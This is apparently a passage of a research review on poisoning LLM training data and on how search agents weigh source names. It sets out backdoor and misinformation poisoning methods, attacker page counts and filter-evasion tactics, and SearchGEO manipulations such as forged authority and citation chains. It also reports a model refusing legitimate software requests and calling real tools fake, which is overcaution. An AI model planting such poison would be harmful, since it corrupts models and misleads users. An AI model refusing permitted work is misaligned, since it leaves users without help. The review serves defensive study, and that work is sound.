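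After the researchers warned them, the publishers of six datasets added hashes, short fingerprints that let users reject an image that has changed. This check also rejects harmless images, because websites often resize or recompress pictures. In one older dataset of 3.3 million images, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their original fingerprints. Three datasets that came out after the first version of the paper had no fingerprints. For Wikipedia, the researchers suggested copying articles in random order or holding each snapshot for a day so that editors could correct it. Researchers at Wikimedia, which runs the site, acknowledged the problem, but the paper doesn't report a change.

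Carlini and colleagues also looked for real attacks on two of the datasets and found none. The one suspicious domain belonged to a speculator who answered every image request with an advertisement.

Common Crawl stores the pages themselves, so buying a domain today doesn't alter last year's crawl. An attacker has to get text onto a page before the crawler visits it. The researchers had no simple defence against this, because there is no trusted copy of the web to compare a page with, and "any notion of which domains to trust is ad-hoc at best".

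### From a comment box to a corpus

Comments are an easy way to put text on other people's websites. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, a July 2026 study by Victoria Graf and colleagues, estimates how often a planted comment would reach a training corpus. It splits the inclusion probability into three stages:

P(included) = P(page has comments) × P(comment survives text extraction) × P(page passes the filters)

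For the first stage, the researchers scanned 181,857 pages from Common Crawl's December 2025 crawl and found a comment system on 3.4% of them.

The researchers replaced existing comments in stored copies of the pages with their own, without posting anything on real websites. The planted comments were short questions and answers averaging 37.5 words in total. The researchers then extracted the plain text with a tool that was used for the Dolma 3 corpus and tries to discard menus and other clutter. The planted comments survived extraction 71.9% of the time.

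The third stage applied Dolma 3's filters in order. Rules about length, symbols, repetition and blocked addresses let through 28.8% of the pages. Of those, 40.4% passed the tests for English, and 47.1% of the rest had a high enough quality score. Multiplying the three gives 5.5%, so the inclusion probability is

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 = 0.0013, or about 0.13%

Pages with their original comments passed the filters 7.2% of the time, not much more than the 5.5% for pages with injected comments. The filters score a page as a whole, so a short comment seldom changes the result. Graf and colleagues also had a language model revise the wording of its comments over several rounds, using the filter results as feedback, but the pass rate did not improve significantly.

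They compare their result with Wikipedia, which supplies 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, but that is a share of the finished corpus, while 0.13% is a share of the crawled pages before filtering. Because filters discard most pages, planted comments would make up a larger share of the finished corpus. In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, FineWeb's filters kept 8.7% of a sample of raw crawl pages. At that rate, the share would be 0.13/8.7, or about 1.5%. This is an upper limit, because someone would have to post on every page that has a comment section to reach it.

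The estimate also depends on the filters. *Anti-AI in the Wild* tested text from Poison Fountain, a service that feeds crawlers fluent documents with deliberate errors. DCLM-Baseline's filters kept 0.1% of these documents, FineWeb's kept 13.0%, and C4's kept 50.8%. These were whole documents rather than comments, but the range suggests that 5.5% could be far too high or too low for another corpus. No one appears to have repeated the comment study with different filters.

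### Why advertisements fail and what rewriting removes

An advertiser can also put text on thousands of sites without asking each owner, but Graf and colleagues found that this text doesn't reach the corpus. Common Crawl saves a page as the server sends it, before any scripts run, when an automated advertisement is usually an empty box with instructions to auction the space. The researchers found no text advertisements in more than a million advertising slots on 330,567 stored pages.

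They then loaded 10,000 pages in a real browser so the advertisements would appear. About three quarters of the slots held a document supplied by the advertising company, which the browser keeps separate from the surrounding page. Another 5.6% contained readable text, but none of it came from an advertiser. Most was Google's own list of suggested topics, and the rest was stray program code.

After filtering, some dataset builders also have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose. Graf and colleagues tested this on four kinds of planted text by asking GPT-4o-mini to paraphrase each page in the style of Wikipedia.

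| Planted text | Share that survived rewriting |
|---|---|
| A claim that one company's product is better than another's | 65.3% |
| A trigger phrase attached to a harmful answer | 6.7% |
| A trigger phrase followed by random characters | 1.2% |
| A trigger phrase followed by a repeat of the question | 1.0% |

Using a model to tidy up prose protects much better against hidden triggers than against misinformation. The model drops odd strings because they look like mistakes, but a fluent false claim doesn't look like one.

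### The 250-document result

A backdoor is a behaviour that a model shows only when a particular trigger appears in its input. Earlier studies of backdoors in pretraining assumed that the attacker controlled a fixed percentage of the data. *Persistent Pre-training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024), for example, trained models of up to seven billion parameters on 100 billion tokens and poisoned as much as 0.1% of the text. At that rate, an attacker would need to poison 260 million tokens to target a large model trained on 260 billion.

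Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, kept the number of poisoned documents fixed instead. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, giving larger models proportionally more text. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. They wanted the model to produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 of these documents through the training data and ran each configuration three times, training 72 models in all.

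The measure of success was how much the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's output. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is, and a rise of 50 meant that the output was noticeably garbled. The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250 the rise was above 200 at every model size.

The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, yet the effect was about the same. One explanation is that larger models need fewer examples to learn, which offsets the extra clean text in their training data.

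This result has a narrow scope. Producing gibberish is a nuisance, and Souly and colleagues chose it because they could measure it without further training. They also added the documents directly to the training data, so no crawler could miss them and no filter could remove them. They did not test whether the backdoor would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a related experiment, a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German slowly weakened as training on clean text continued.

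Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested whether a backdoor survives later training. They pretrained models of up to four billion parameters on text containing a hidden rule, then used clean data to train them as agents that type commands on a computer. The backdoor survived and was stronger in larger models. With about 500,000 poisoned documents, 0.1% of the training text, the largest agent issued the attacker's command in at least one of 32 attempts on 92.7% of prompts with one kind of trigger and 10.5% with another. With only 2,500 poisoned documents, the rate for the weaker trigger fell to 1.4%, though this result comes from a single training run. Although 250 documents were enough to teach models one simple habit, a more useful backdoor that lasts through later training may need many more.

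### How many pages an attacker would need

Graf and colleagues combine their inclusion probability with the 250-document result. To get n documents into a corpus when each attempt succeeds with probability p, an attacker has to try about n/p pages:

250 / 0.0013 ≈ 190,000 pages

Software that posts comments automatically could manage that many. But the calculation rests on several assumptions, and some of them favour the attacker.

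The calculation counts every page with a comment system as open to anyone. In a separate, larger sample, only 23% of pages with comments accepted them from people without an account. If those were the only usable pages, the attacker would have to try about 820,000 pages. The calculation also assumes that the crawler returns to the page, and that no moderator or spam filter removes the comment first. The sampled pages were already in one crawl, but the next crawl may skip many of them.

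The weakest assumption is that a comment counts as one of the 250 documents. Souly and colleagues' documents averaged 1,680 tokens, whereas a comment of 37.5 words has about 50, so 250 comments would contain 12,500 tokens, or 3% of what the experiment used. Gibberish would also be more likely than a fluent comment to fail a quality filter. If the builder trained only on rewritten pages, 1.2% of such comments would survive the rewriting, and the attacker would need around 16 million pages.

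But an attacker needn't choose pages at random. Most of the 190,000 pages have no comment section, so they couldn't post there anyway. The next table gives the figure for more selective attackers, assuming the study's other rates stay the same.

| Pages the attacker tries | Chance that a comment gets in | Pages needed for 250 |
|---|---|---|
| Any page in the crawl | 0.13% | 190,000 |
| Only pages with comments | 3.9% | 6,300 |
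| Only English pages with comments | 9.8% | 2,600 |
| Only pages that would pass the filters anyway | Up to 72% | 350 or more |

The scenario in the last row is possible because the makers of open corpora publish their filters, so anyone can run a page through them before posting. Choosing the right pages would help an attacker far more than polishing the comment. The 0.13% figure therefore applies to indiscriminate spam and is a poor guide to what a careful campaign could achieve.

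### Changing what a model believes

A fake support number or a false claim about a company needs no trigger, because the attacker wants the model to repeat it to anyone who asks. Getting a model to do this is probably harder than planting a backdoor, because a claim about a well-known company competes with everything else the model reads about that company. A backdoor's rare trigger phrase appears almost nowhere else in the corpus, so nothing there contradicts what the model learns about it.

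Graf and colleagues tested how planted text affects a model, using three pairs of rivals: Citroën and Renault, Boeing and Airbus, and Pfizer and Moderna. For each pair, they wrote 60 short questions with answers that favoured the first company, mixed 40 into the training data and kept 20 for testing. They trained models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters, with planted text making up 0.001%, 0.01% or 0.1% of the tokens. The score is how often a model assigned a higher probability to the answer favouring the first company than to the same answer with the names swapped. Models trained on clean text scored between 52% and 55%.

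The planted text shifted this preference. At the lowest rate, the largest model's score rose from 52.5% to 63.7%, and at the highest rate it reached 71.5%. Each model then went through instruction tuning, a second stage of training on clean examples of requests and good answers. Afterwards, the largest model scored only two or three points higher than one trained without the planted text.

The number of planted comments seems to matter more than their share of the text, much as in the backdoor experiments. The table converts the study's percentages into approximate comment counts, at 50 tokens per comment.

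| Model size | Share of tokens | Planted comments | Shift before instruction tuning | Shift after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 0.01% | 5,200 | +9.5 points | +5.5 |
| 709 million | 0.001% | 5,700 | +11.1 | +1.5 |
| 65 million | 0.1% | 52,000 | +18.6 | +7.4 |
| 709 million | 0.01% | 57,000 | +17.6 | +2.7 |
| 1.3 billion | 0.001% | 10,400 | +11.2 | +2.3 |
| 1.3 billion | 0.1% | 1,040,000 | +19.0 | +2.6 |

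In the first two rows, both models trained on between 5,000 and 6,000 planted comments and shifted by similar amounts, although the larger one trained on eleven times as much ordinary text. The next two rows show the same pattern with about ten times as many comments. After instruction tuning, however, much less of the shift remained in the larger model, and a hundredfold increase in planted comments made almost no difference to the 1.3-billion-parameter model.

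The comments without labels looked the most natural but were the least effective. Other versions had labels such as "User" and "Assistant" or "Q" and "A", which a filter could easily spot. The unlabeled comments shifted the largest model by 18.2 points before instruction tuning, but the effect was gone afterwards.

These results are reassuring about preferences between famous brands, with some reservations. The scores rest on 60 test questions, so a two-point difference may be noise. The largest model is tiny by current standards. The test also compares the likelihood of two prepared answers rather than measuring what a model would write. Even so, the smallest dose for the 1.3-billion-parameter model was 10,400 comments. At a survival rate of 3.9%, an attacker would have to post on roughly 260,000 pages to deliver that dose, and the resulting shift mostly disappears.

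None of these studies tested a customer support phone number. Instruction tuning may have reduced the brand preferences because it trains a model to give balanced answers, so a plain fact such as a phone number might last longer. A small company's real number may also appear on only a few pages, so the training data would contain little correct text to counter a false one.

### False facts in later updates

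Developers also update existing models by continuing their training on recently collected text. *Layer of Truth* (2025) describes the risk of poisoning by repetition, in which a false statement appears often enough during such an update to displace what the model had learned. An update normally uses much less text than the original training, so the same number of planted pages makes up a larger share of the update's text.

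In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) continued training eight models on statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin", with 1,000 statements for each altered fact. In direct comparisons of the true and false capitals, the models preferred the false one 95.8% to 100% of the time.

The false capital had much less influence on decisions. In a second test, a simple program picked a country's capital from eight cities, using only a model's yes-or-no answers to questions such as whether the capital was one of four named cities. It picked the false capital only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than with models trained on true statements. However, accuracy fell by up to 26.4 points, because the models' mixed-up answers also led the program to cities that were neither the true capital nor the false one. Testing a model with a direct question can therefore overstate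 how far a false fact has spread and miss other damage.

Tian and Rizoiu also tested real misinformation. During Australia's 2019–20 bushfires, Facebook posts claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson. Police had taken legal action against 183 people, but charged only 24 of them over deliberately lit fires. After a model was trained on the posts, 15 of its 36 answers about the fires presented arson arrests as fact, compared with 1 of 36 after training on neutral text. Most of the questions didn't mention arson. But the posts made up 1.76% of the training tokens, 1,760 times the lowest rate in the brand experiments. Comments scattered across the web would be very unlikely to reach that density.

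### Planted text in the wild

Common Crawl has kept collecting text meant to trap or mislead AI systems. *Anti-AI in the Wild* found that in the first half of 2026 it stored 564 different documents from three sites that serve machine-made junk or deliberate errors. The developers of the tools that generate this text ran all three sites. Five other sites the researchers checked had contributed nothing. For example, one blocked AI crawlers, and Common Crawl had no record of another. The researchers didn't train a model on any of this material, so its effect is unknown.

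Propaganda has also reached Common Crawl. DFRLab, a group that investigates online disinformation, reports in *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) that an audit found material there from the Pravda network, a collection of pro-Kremlin websites that has published millions of items. DFRLab considers it almost certain that the network aims to influence language models' answers. Like the junk sites, the network publishes on its own domains, so this finding is not evidence about text that benefits from another site's reputation.

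A May 2024 report in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports on problems with AI, provides the closest known link between spam on a reputable site and a commercial model's training. Google had indexed a search page from a US National Institutes of Health website, and the page listed a Chinese pornography site. This looks like reflected search poisoning. The pornography site's name also appeared in at least five Chinese tokens in GPT-4o's vocabulary.

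This doesn't show that OpenAI's data included the page. The name must have appeared in many other places to become part of a token. Any effect on GPT-4o was probably accidental.

### Whether a reputable host helps

None of these experiments measured whether planted text does better on a reputable site. Graf et al. sampled pages from the whole crawl and did not separate universities or newspapers from hobby blogs. Souly et al. and Hu et al. put their documents straight into the training data, so the documents had no host site.

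What is known about crawling and filtering suggests that a domain's reputation could make injected text either more or less likely to reach a training set. Common Crawl prioritizes well-linked domains, so text planted there has more chances to be collected. A comment under a long, well-edited article may also pass the filters more easily, though an equally good article on an obscure site would help just as much.

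Reputable sites may also have a higher publication barrier, meaning that it is harder for outsiders to get content published on them. They can moderate comments, require an account or not allow comments at all. To use two invented figures, suppose that strangers can comment on only 1% of a newspaper's pages, but 20% of those pages pass the filters. The inclusion probability would be 0.01 × 0.719 × 0.20, or 0.14%, almost the same as the average for the whole crawl. Even if reputation strongly affected each stage, the effects could cancel out.

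Wikipedia is the only well-known host for which these studies give a separate figure. A well-timed Wikipedia edit has a 6.5% chance of reaching a snapshot, compared with 3.9% for a comment on a page that accepts comments. But the Wikipedia figure doesn't account for any filtering, so it doesn't show that a famous host is an advantage.

Researchers could measure the effect by grouping Graf and colleagues' pages by the harmonic centrality of their domains and calculating the three rates for each group. The existing sample is too small for this. About 6,200 of its pages had comments, and at a survival rate of 3.9%, only about 240 planted comments would have survived, or around 24 in each of ten groups. The code is public, so a larger sample is feasible.

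An attacker who hijacks a site controls whole pages and doesn't need a comment section. The invented university had 2,000 injected pages, and a typical crawl picked up about 40 of them. If FineWeb's filters kept 8.7% of those, the same share they kept of raw crawl pages, three or four would reach the corpus. An attacker would need about 70 such universities to place 250 documents. Frieß and colleagues found 264 hijacked university subdomains, so spammers have already worked on this scale. However, fewer than 8.7% of spammers' usual pages would probably pass the filters, because many are near-copies of one template. An attacker targeting a training set would have to write better pages than a spammer needs for a search engine.

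## How language models weigh the name of a source

Pretraining text rarely includes the address of the page it came from, but a search assistant normally gets each result's address along with its title and text. The assistant could therefore give a claim more weight because of the site it appears on. Researchers test this by attaching different source names to the same text. They say a model "prefers" a source when it picks that source's version more often.

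### Government, newspaper or stranger

Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 models pairs of tables about invented people, buildings and products. The two tables disagreed on one detail, such as a woman's date of birth, and the model had to choose an answer. Each pair appeared once without sources and once with invented ones, such as the Civil Registry of Silverbine Heights for one table and the user @GrantedMortal7505 for the other. Because the subjects were invented, the models couldn't have learned the right answers in training.

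The researchers measured preference as

preference for A's source = P(A, with sources) − P(A, without sources)

where P(A) is the probability that the model gives to table A's answer rather than table B's. Suppose a model gives A's answer 50% without sources, and 62% when A comes from the registry and B from the user. Its preference for the registry is then 12 points. The researchers averaged this over 7,440 pairs and showed each pair in both orders, because many models favour a table for its position.

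Every model preferred a table with a named source to one marked "No source available". Government agencies ranked first overall, followed by newspapers, then private individuals and social media users. Eleven of the 13 models ranked both kinds of institution above both kinds of individual. Models also favored newspapers with a larger circulation and accounts with more followers. Most models still chose a side when they could respond that the question had no answer.

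These preferences weakened when a less credible source repeated itself. The researchers set one government table against social media users in three ways. For each, they measured how far the average model moved towards the users, compared with when a single user supplied a single table.

| What contradicts the government | Average shift towards social media | Which side the models then preferred |
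|---|---|---|
| One table that names two users | 6.2 points | Government |
| Two identical tables from two users | 33.9 points | Social media |
| Two identical tables from the same user | 30.0 points | Social media |

A second source supporting the same claim made little difference unless the text also appeared twice. Mass-produced spam is repetitive by design, so a search assistant that retrieves several near-copies of a page may be easy to sway. Removing duplicates first would solve the problem in this experiment, but Schuster and colleagues point out that real pages seldom match so exactly. Their models also chose between two fixed answers without reasoning step by step, unlike a search assistant.

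### Real brands and swapped labels

*In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) tested how 12 models respond to the names of real news outlets, journals and shops. The researchers showed each model two items with the same meaning under different names and asked, for instance, which news story met higher journalistic standards. The larger models had stronger preferences and mostly agreed with one another.

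The preferences depended on the subject. Models chose a paper labelled with the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time when the topic was health, but only 19% when it was computer vision. A single PageRank score for the journal's website would be the same for both topics.

Web addresses and social media handles mostly produced the same rankings as brand names if they resembled the name. GPT-4.1 Nano chose the Associated Press's fact-checking service 80% of the time under its full name but only 53% under its handle, @apfactcheck. Khan and colleagues warn that an impersonator could exploit this reliance on resemblance.

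They also had models choose among three real articles on each of 3,855 news events, one each from a left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning outlet. When the researchers swapped the outlets' names, the models' choices shifted accordingly, and models picked articles with a right-leaning perspective if they carried a left-leaning or centrist label. *Brand-as-Memory* (2026) found a similar effect in models that read images as well as text. The news brand influenced their credibility ratings 1.79 times as much as the content did, although other tests showed that the models could tell good content from bad.

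In *Source Preference in the Wild*, Song, Park and colleagues (2026) tested models in conditions closer to ordinary use. Twelve models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.7 Flash, searched the web for products, hotels and scholarly papers in response to 4,822 requests. Another model, which couldn't see the source names, checked which of the user's requirements each result met. The researchers then compared results that met the same requirements and appeared at the same position in the list.

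Of the 144 pairings of 12 models with the 12 most common sites, 110 showed a clear preference for or against the site. The median model picked a preferred site's items 15 percentage points more often than an average site's, and an avoided site's items 18 points less often. All 12 models preferred Walmart, but only two preferred Target, another general retailer.

This can leave users with worse results. The researchers looked at pairs of items in which one met one fewer requirement than the other and the agent picked exactly one. When the worse item came from a preferred site and the better one from an avoided site, agents picked the worse item 68% of the time. With the sites reversed, they did so 2% of the time.

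To isolate the effect of the name, Song and colleagues swapped the source labels within pairs of equally good items. The next table shows how many percentage points more often a model chose an item under a preferred name than under an avoided one. The averages are simple means of the 12 models' results.

| Items | Smallest difference | Average | Largest difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Products | 19.2 | 39.2 | 64.7 |
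| Hotels | 2.5 | 11.3 | 24.1 |
| Scholarly papers | 8.8 | 13.8 | 21.4 |

A difference of 64.7 points means that the model, Llama 4 Maverick, chose the product with the preferred name about 82 times in 100.

Most of this influence comes from the web address. When Song and colleagues hid all source information in the search results, the models' preferences weakened. Restoring only the addresses brought back more than 80% of the lost effect in nine of the 11 models compared. An outsider who gets a page onto a preferred domain therefore gains the part of the source information that influences models most.

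### Authority and false claims

These experiments mostly concern choices between equally good items or equally plausible facts. *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026) tested false claims on deep-research systems, which run many searches and write a report. The systems adopted misleading claims from high-authority sources 61.0% of the time, compared with 57.7% for medium-authority sources and 46.2% for low-authority ones. Format made a larger difference, with claims laid out as research papers succeeding 61.0% of the time and those laid out as social media posts 37.5%. A PDF that looks like a paper and is hosted on a university's server would have both advantages.

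A respected name can make some claims more persuasive and others less so. In *Confident but Conflicted* (2026), attributing clearly false claims to the World Health Organization moved four models slightly towards believing them, but attributing absolute claims to it made the models less inclined to believe them. A modest falsehood, such as a wrong phone number, may therefore gain more from appearing on a reputable domain than an outlandish claim would.

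### Causes and remedies

Training can unintentionally create a source preference. Song and colleagues invented pairs of shops, with names such as Kelto and Varnis, and trained three small models on 5,000 choices between a better product and a worse one. The correct choice depended only on the product, but one shop's name appeared on the better product 80% of the time. The trained models chose that shop 70% to 75% of the time when both products were equally good. When the training data split the better products evenly between the shops, the models chose each shop close to 50% of the time. Balanced training also removed most of an existing preference for Amazon over three rivals.

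A source's name matters more when other information is missing. When a page gave no price, the researchers noticed agents justifying a choice by saying that the shop was usually cheap. Adding the same price to both products made all five models tested choose the preferred shop less often, by 3 to 28 percentage points. Missing prices may be one reason why labels had their largest effect on shopping.

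Telling a model to ignore the source works poorly. Khan and colleagues told models not to favour any outlet, which had little effect and sometimes strengthened the preference. Song and colleagues told models that a shop's address had no connection with its prices, which changed the results by no more than 1.3 points. Schuster and colleagues asked models to judge credibility and disregard repetition. This helped but usually didn't restore the original ranking of sources.

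Telling a model what to look for works better. GPT-4.1 Nano chose the cheapest Amazon seller 48.4% of the time without guidance and 70% of the time when Khan and colleagues told it to focus on price. Song and colleagues told models that a shop's rival was usually cheap, which weakened the preference for the shop by 7 to 23 points, though this replaces one assumption with another.

Further training can also reduce the effect of repetition. Schuster and colleagues trained a small model, Gemma 3 4B, to respond to repeated information as it had when the information appeared only once. Combined with a prompt about credibility, this training cut the effect of repetition by 79.2% in a test that set government tables against unsourced ones. The model kept 72.5% of its original preference for the government source. The researchers haven't shown that the method works on ordinary web pages.

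### How models rate 10,000 domains

Preferring well-known sources is useful if a model can tell which sites deserve that preference. In *AuthorityBench*, Yao, Zhang and Bi (2026) asked five open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters to rate the authority of 10,000 domains from 0 to 9, then compared the ratings with PageRank scores on the same scale. They measured agreement with a rank correlation, which is 1 if two orderings match exactly and 0 if they are unrelated.

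The largest model, Qwen3 32B, reached 0.75 when it scored domains in pairs from their names alone. The smaller models' best results ranged from 0.66 to 0.73. Models can therefore predict fairly well which sites have many important links without seeing the links.

Adding text from the sites usually made the ratings worse when models compared several domains at once. For lists of ten domains, Qwen3 32B's correlation fell from 0.74 to 0.63, and Llama 3 8B's fell from 0.66 to 0.27. Yao and colleagues suggest that authority is different from good style, and that ten long extracts distract a model from the names. When models rated one domain at a time, the text made less difference and sometimes helped.

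Text helped most when two domains had similar PageRank scores. Qwen3 32B correctly identified which of two such sites had more authority 37% of the time without text and 73% with it. Guessing would be right about 50% of the time, so difficulty alone can't explain the 37%. On pairs with very different scores, the model's accuracy fell from 99% to 95% when it was given the text.

"Worse" here means further from PageRank, which doesn't measure accuracy. A model that lowers its rating of a famous site after reading the site's poor content scores worse, though the lower rating may be the better judgement. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, rated social media sites 1.5 points above PageRank when given only their names, and 0.2 points below it when also given their text.

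The models also gave government and education sites much higher scores than PageRank did. Qwen3 14B gave .gov domains an average score of 8.97 out of 9, while their average PageRank was 5.68. Yao and colleagues consider the higher scores correct, because registration is restricted and a small official site may have few links. But if every government site scores nearly 9, the scores can hardly distinguish the sites that attackers have broken into.

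Names are a weaker guide to unfamiliar sites. *Can temporal article-level credibility signals improve domain-level credibility prediction?* (2026) describes a model that gave migrationcenter.co.uk a medium credibility rating because the name suggested expertise in immigration. Media Bias/Fact Check, a service that rates news sites, gives the site a low rating. *ClaimMirage* (2026) found that including a claim of safety in a domain name, which anyone can do when registering one, can change whether a model judges the domain to be a threat.

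### What filtering by authority gains

Yao and colleagues then tested whether these ratings improve answers. They wrote 120 yes-or-no questions on medicine, science and current affairs, and collected ten web pages for each, chosen to include sites with both high and low PageRank. A model scored the pages, kept the top one, three or five, and answered from those. The authority filter used only the pages' addresses. The relevance filter scored whether a page was on the subject, and the usefulness filter scored whether it would help answer the question.

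The table gives the percentage of correct answers. Each filtered cell lists the results with one, three and five pages kept.

| Model | No filter | Relevance | Usefulness | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 53.3 | 48.3 / 51.7 / 51.7 | 51.7 / 58.3 / 58.3 | 66.7 / 69.2 / 69.2 |
| Qwen3 14B | 58.3 | 51.7 / 45.0 / 45.0 | 60.0 / 66.7 / 66.7 | 76.7 / 75.0 / 73.3 |
| Qwen3 32B | 55.0 | 63.3 / 58.3 / 60.0 | 65.0 / 63.3 / 60.0 | 70.0 / 68.3 / 70.0 |
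| Llama 3 8B | 50.8 | 37.5 / 41.7 / 41.7 | 49.2 / 52.5 / 52.5 | 64.2 / 64.2 / 64.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.5 | 42.5 / 55.0 / 55.0 | 51.7 / 48.3 / 48.3 | 63.3 / 71.8 / 71.8 |

The authority filter performed best in every row and at every setting. When it kept three pages, it raised average accuracy from 55.0% to 69.7%, or about 18 more correct answers out of 120. Filtering by relevance made four of the five models less accurate, probably because a false page can be just as relevant as a true one.

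This is the best evidence for using reputation. The filter involves no fact-checking and ignores the pages' content, yet it turns models that barely beat guessing into moderately accurate ones. However, the test included many bad pages, on subjects where unreliable sites often mislead, so the gain may be much smaller elsewhere. In *ConflictScore* (2026), having another model check the trustworthiness of retrieved documents raised the score on a test of common misconceptions only from 85.03 to 85.19.

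A simpler method gives each type of source a fixed weight and multiplies it by how closely a document matches the query. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon (2026), in *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tried this on 120 health documents and raised the precision of the top five results from 0.48 to 0.72. It worked because the unreliable documents were labeled as coming from unreliable sources. An injected page on a hospital's website would carry the hospital's label and so receive the hospital's weight.

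### Forged authority and false consensus

Attackers can also try to look reputable without access to a reputable site. *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (Chen, Ren and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test called SearchGEO that measures how often this works. It is named after generative engine optimization (GEO), which means writing and placing content so that search assistants cite or repeat it.

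The researchers asked 13 models 44 questions about health, finance, law and consumer technology, such as which password manager to use. They stored real Google results and replaced either the first result or the first three with pages promoting an invented brand. An attack succeeded if the model's final answer recommended that brand. They tested five kinds of manipulation:

| Manipulation | What the model receives | Average success |
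|---|---|---|
| Hidden text | Text in the page's code that a human visitor can't see | 0.3% as instructions, 2.4% as supposed facts |
| Misleading summary | A search summary that promotes the brand above a neutral page | 1.2% |
| Forged authority | One page by an invented institution or expert | 14.2% |
| False consensus | A review, a forum post and a news story that agree without citing each other | 24.8% |
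| Citation chain | An authority page, a review that cites it and a forum post that cites both | 37.2% |

Commands hidden in a page rarely worked, perhaps because developers train models to refuse them. The more successful attacks supplied false evidence instead of commands and left the model to draw the conclusion.

The choice of model mattered a great deal. The last column covers all the attacks, including hidden text and misleading summaries.

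| Model | Forged authority | False consensus | Citation chain | All attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.0% | 2.3% | 2.3% | 0.8% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 6.8% | 9.1% | 22.7% | 6.4% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 9.1% | 2.3% | 29.5% | 7.2% |
| Grok 4.3 | 6.8% | 9.1% | 29.5% | 7.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 11.4% | 9.1% | 31.8% | 9.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18.2% | 27.3% | 29.5% | 12.5% |
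| Qwen3.6 Plus | 13.6% | 29.5% | 40.9% | 14.4% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 25.0% | 29.5% | 45.5% | 17.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 22.7% | 34.1% | 61.4% | 20.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18.2% | 52.3% | 50.0% | 21.2% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 25.0% | 45.5% | 75.0% | 25.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 27.3% | 72.7% | 65.9% | 31.4% |

The two most resistant models appear to resist the attacks in different ways. Claude Sonnet 4.6 often flagged the planted pages as possibly coordinated and answered from other pages. GPT-5.4 mini searched little and seems to have relied on what it already knew. More searching didn't guarantee resistance, since DeepSeek V4 Pro searched the most and still recommended the invented brand in 9.1% of attacks.

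In 15.0% of the cases where a citation chain didn't win a recommendation, it still moved the answer noticeably towards the attacker's claim.

Chen and colleagues also varied the number of planted pages for Gemini 3 Flash. False consensus succeeded 39% of the time with one page, 55% with two and 77% with three. Repeating the same forged authority page made almost no difference. This seems to conflict with Schuster and colleagues' finding that repetition alone could reverse a preference. But the models in Schuster's study saw only two or three short tables and had to choose between two answers, whereas Gemini saw up to ten search results and wrote its own answer. The planted pages' position in the search results had no significant effect.

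A defensive prompt reduced the success of attacks but did not stop them. It contained a ranking of types of evidence and instructions to find two or three independent sources and check that domains were authentic. The overall attack success rate fell from 31.4% to 24.6% for Gemini 3 Flash, from 20.1% to 12.9% for DeepSeek V4 Flash and from 17.4% to 6.1% for MiniMax M2.7. The default settings of OpenClaw, a program for running personal AI agents, also reduced attack success against DeepSeek and MiniMax, but with Gemini they raised the success rate of attacks that used forged authority by 31.8 percentage points, to about 59%.

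### Recommending software

Chen and colleagues ran a separate test on "skills", add-ons that give an AI agent new abilities. A bad recommendation is more dangerous here because the answer may include a command that installs the skill. They wrote ten requests for OpenClaw skills and ran each request with genuine search results, then again with three planted pages promoting a skill that didn't exist.

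Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave no useful answer to any of the ten requests when the results were genuine. In eight, it rejected OpenClaw or its skills as fake or unsafe, though they are real. GPT-5.4 mini answered all ten sensibly. With the planted pages, Claude again refused all ten, while GPT-5.4 mini recommended the invented skill and gave the installation command in all ten.

The researchers repeated the attack on three families of agent software, with six requests each. Claude accepted none of the 18 invented skills, GPT-5.4 mini accepted 17, and the larger GPT-5.5 accepted 16. Claude rejected genuine products in fewer settings, and it rejected none in small tests of another agent program and of ordinary developer tools. When the researchers changed four of the OpenClaw requests so that the skill would only read information, Claude stopped calling the software fake or unsafe but still seldom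 gave a useful answer.

GPT-5.4 mini had resisted almost every attack in the main test, which covered familiar subjects such as password managers. It probably had less knowledge of new agent software to counter the planted pages. Resisting attacks that involve well-known products therefore doesn't show that a model will resist attacks that involve new ones. Claude's perfect score in the main test also has a drawback, since a user who needs a real add-on gets no help.

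### Ordinary errors and hijacked hosts

SearchGEO doesn't measure what happens when an attacker controls part of a trusted site. Its rules exclude real .gov and .edu domains and Wikipedia, and the planted pages came from invented addresses that didn't impersonate real institutions. The 14.2% success rate for forged authority therefore applies to institutions that were absent from the models' training data. The researchers also assumed that the planted pages would reach the search results, but a spammer has to get them there first.

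The same pages would probably do better under a real university's address, because models rate such domains highly and addresses strongly influence their choices. Researchers could test this offline, without breaking into a university's website, by rerunning the forged-authority test with identical text and changing only the address from an invented institute's to a real university's.

Preferring reputable sites helped with ordinary errors in the AuthorityBench questions because a page's address was evidence of who had written it and how carefully. But when spammers inject a page into a reputable site, its address is not evidence of who wrote it.

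A simple model shows how much this matters. Suppose a reputable site is right in 90% of its ordinary disagreements with unknown sites, and that in a share s of all disagreements, the page on the reputable site is injected and false. An assistant that always sides with the reputable site is then right in

0.9 × (1 − s)

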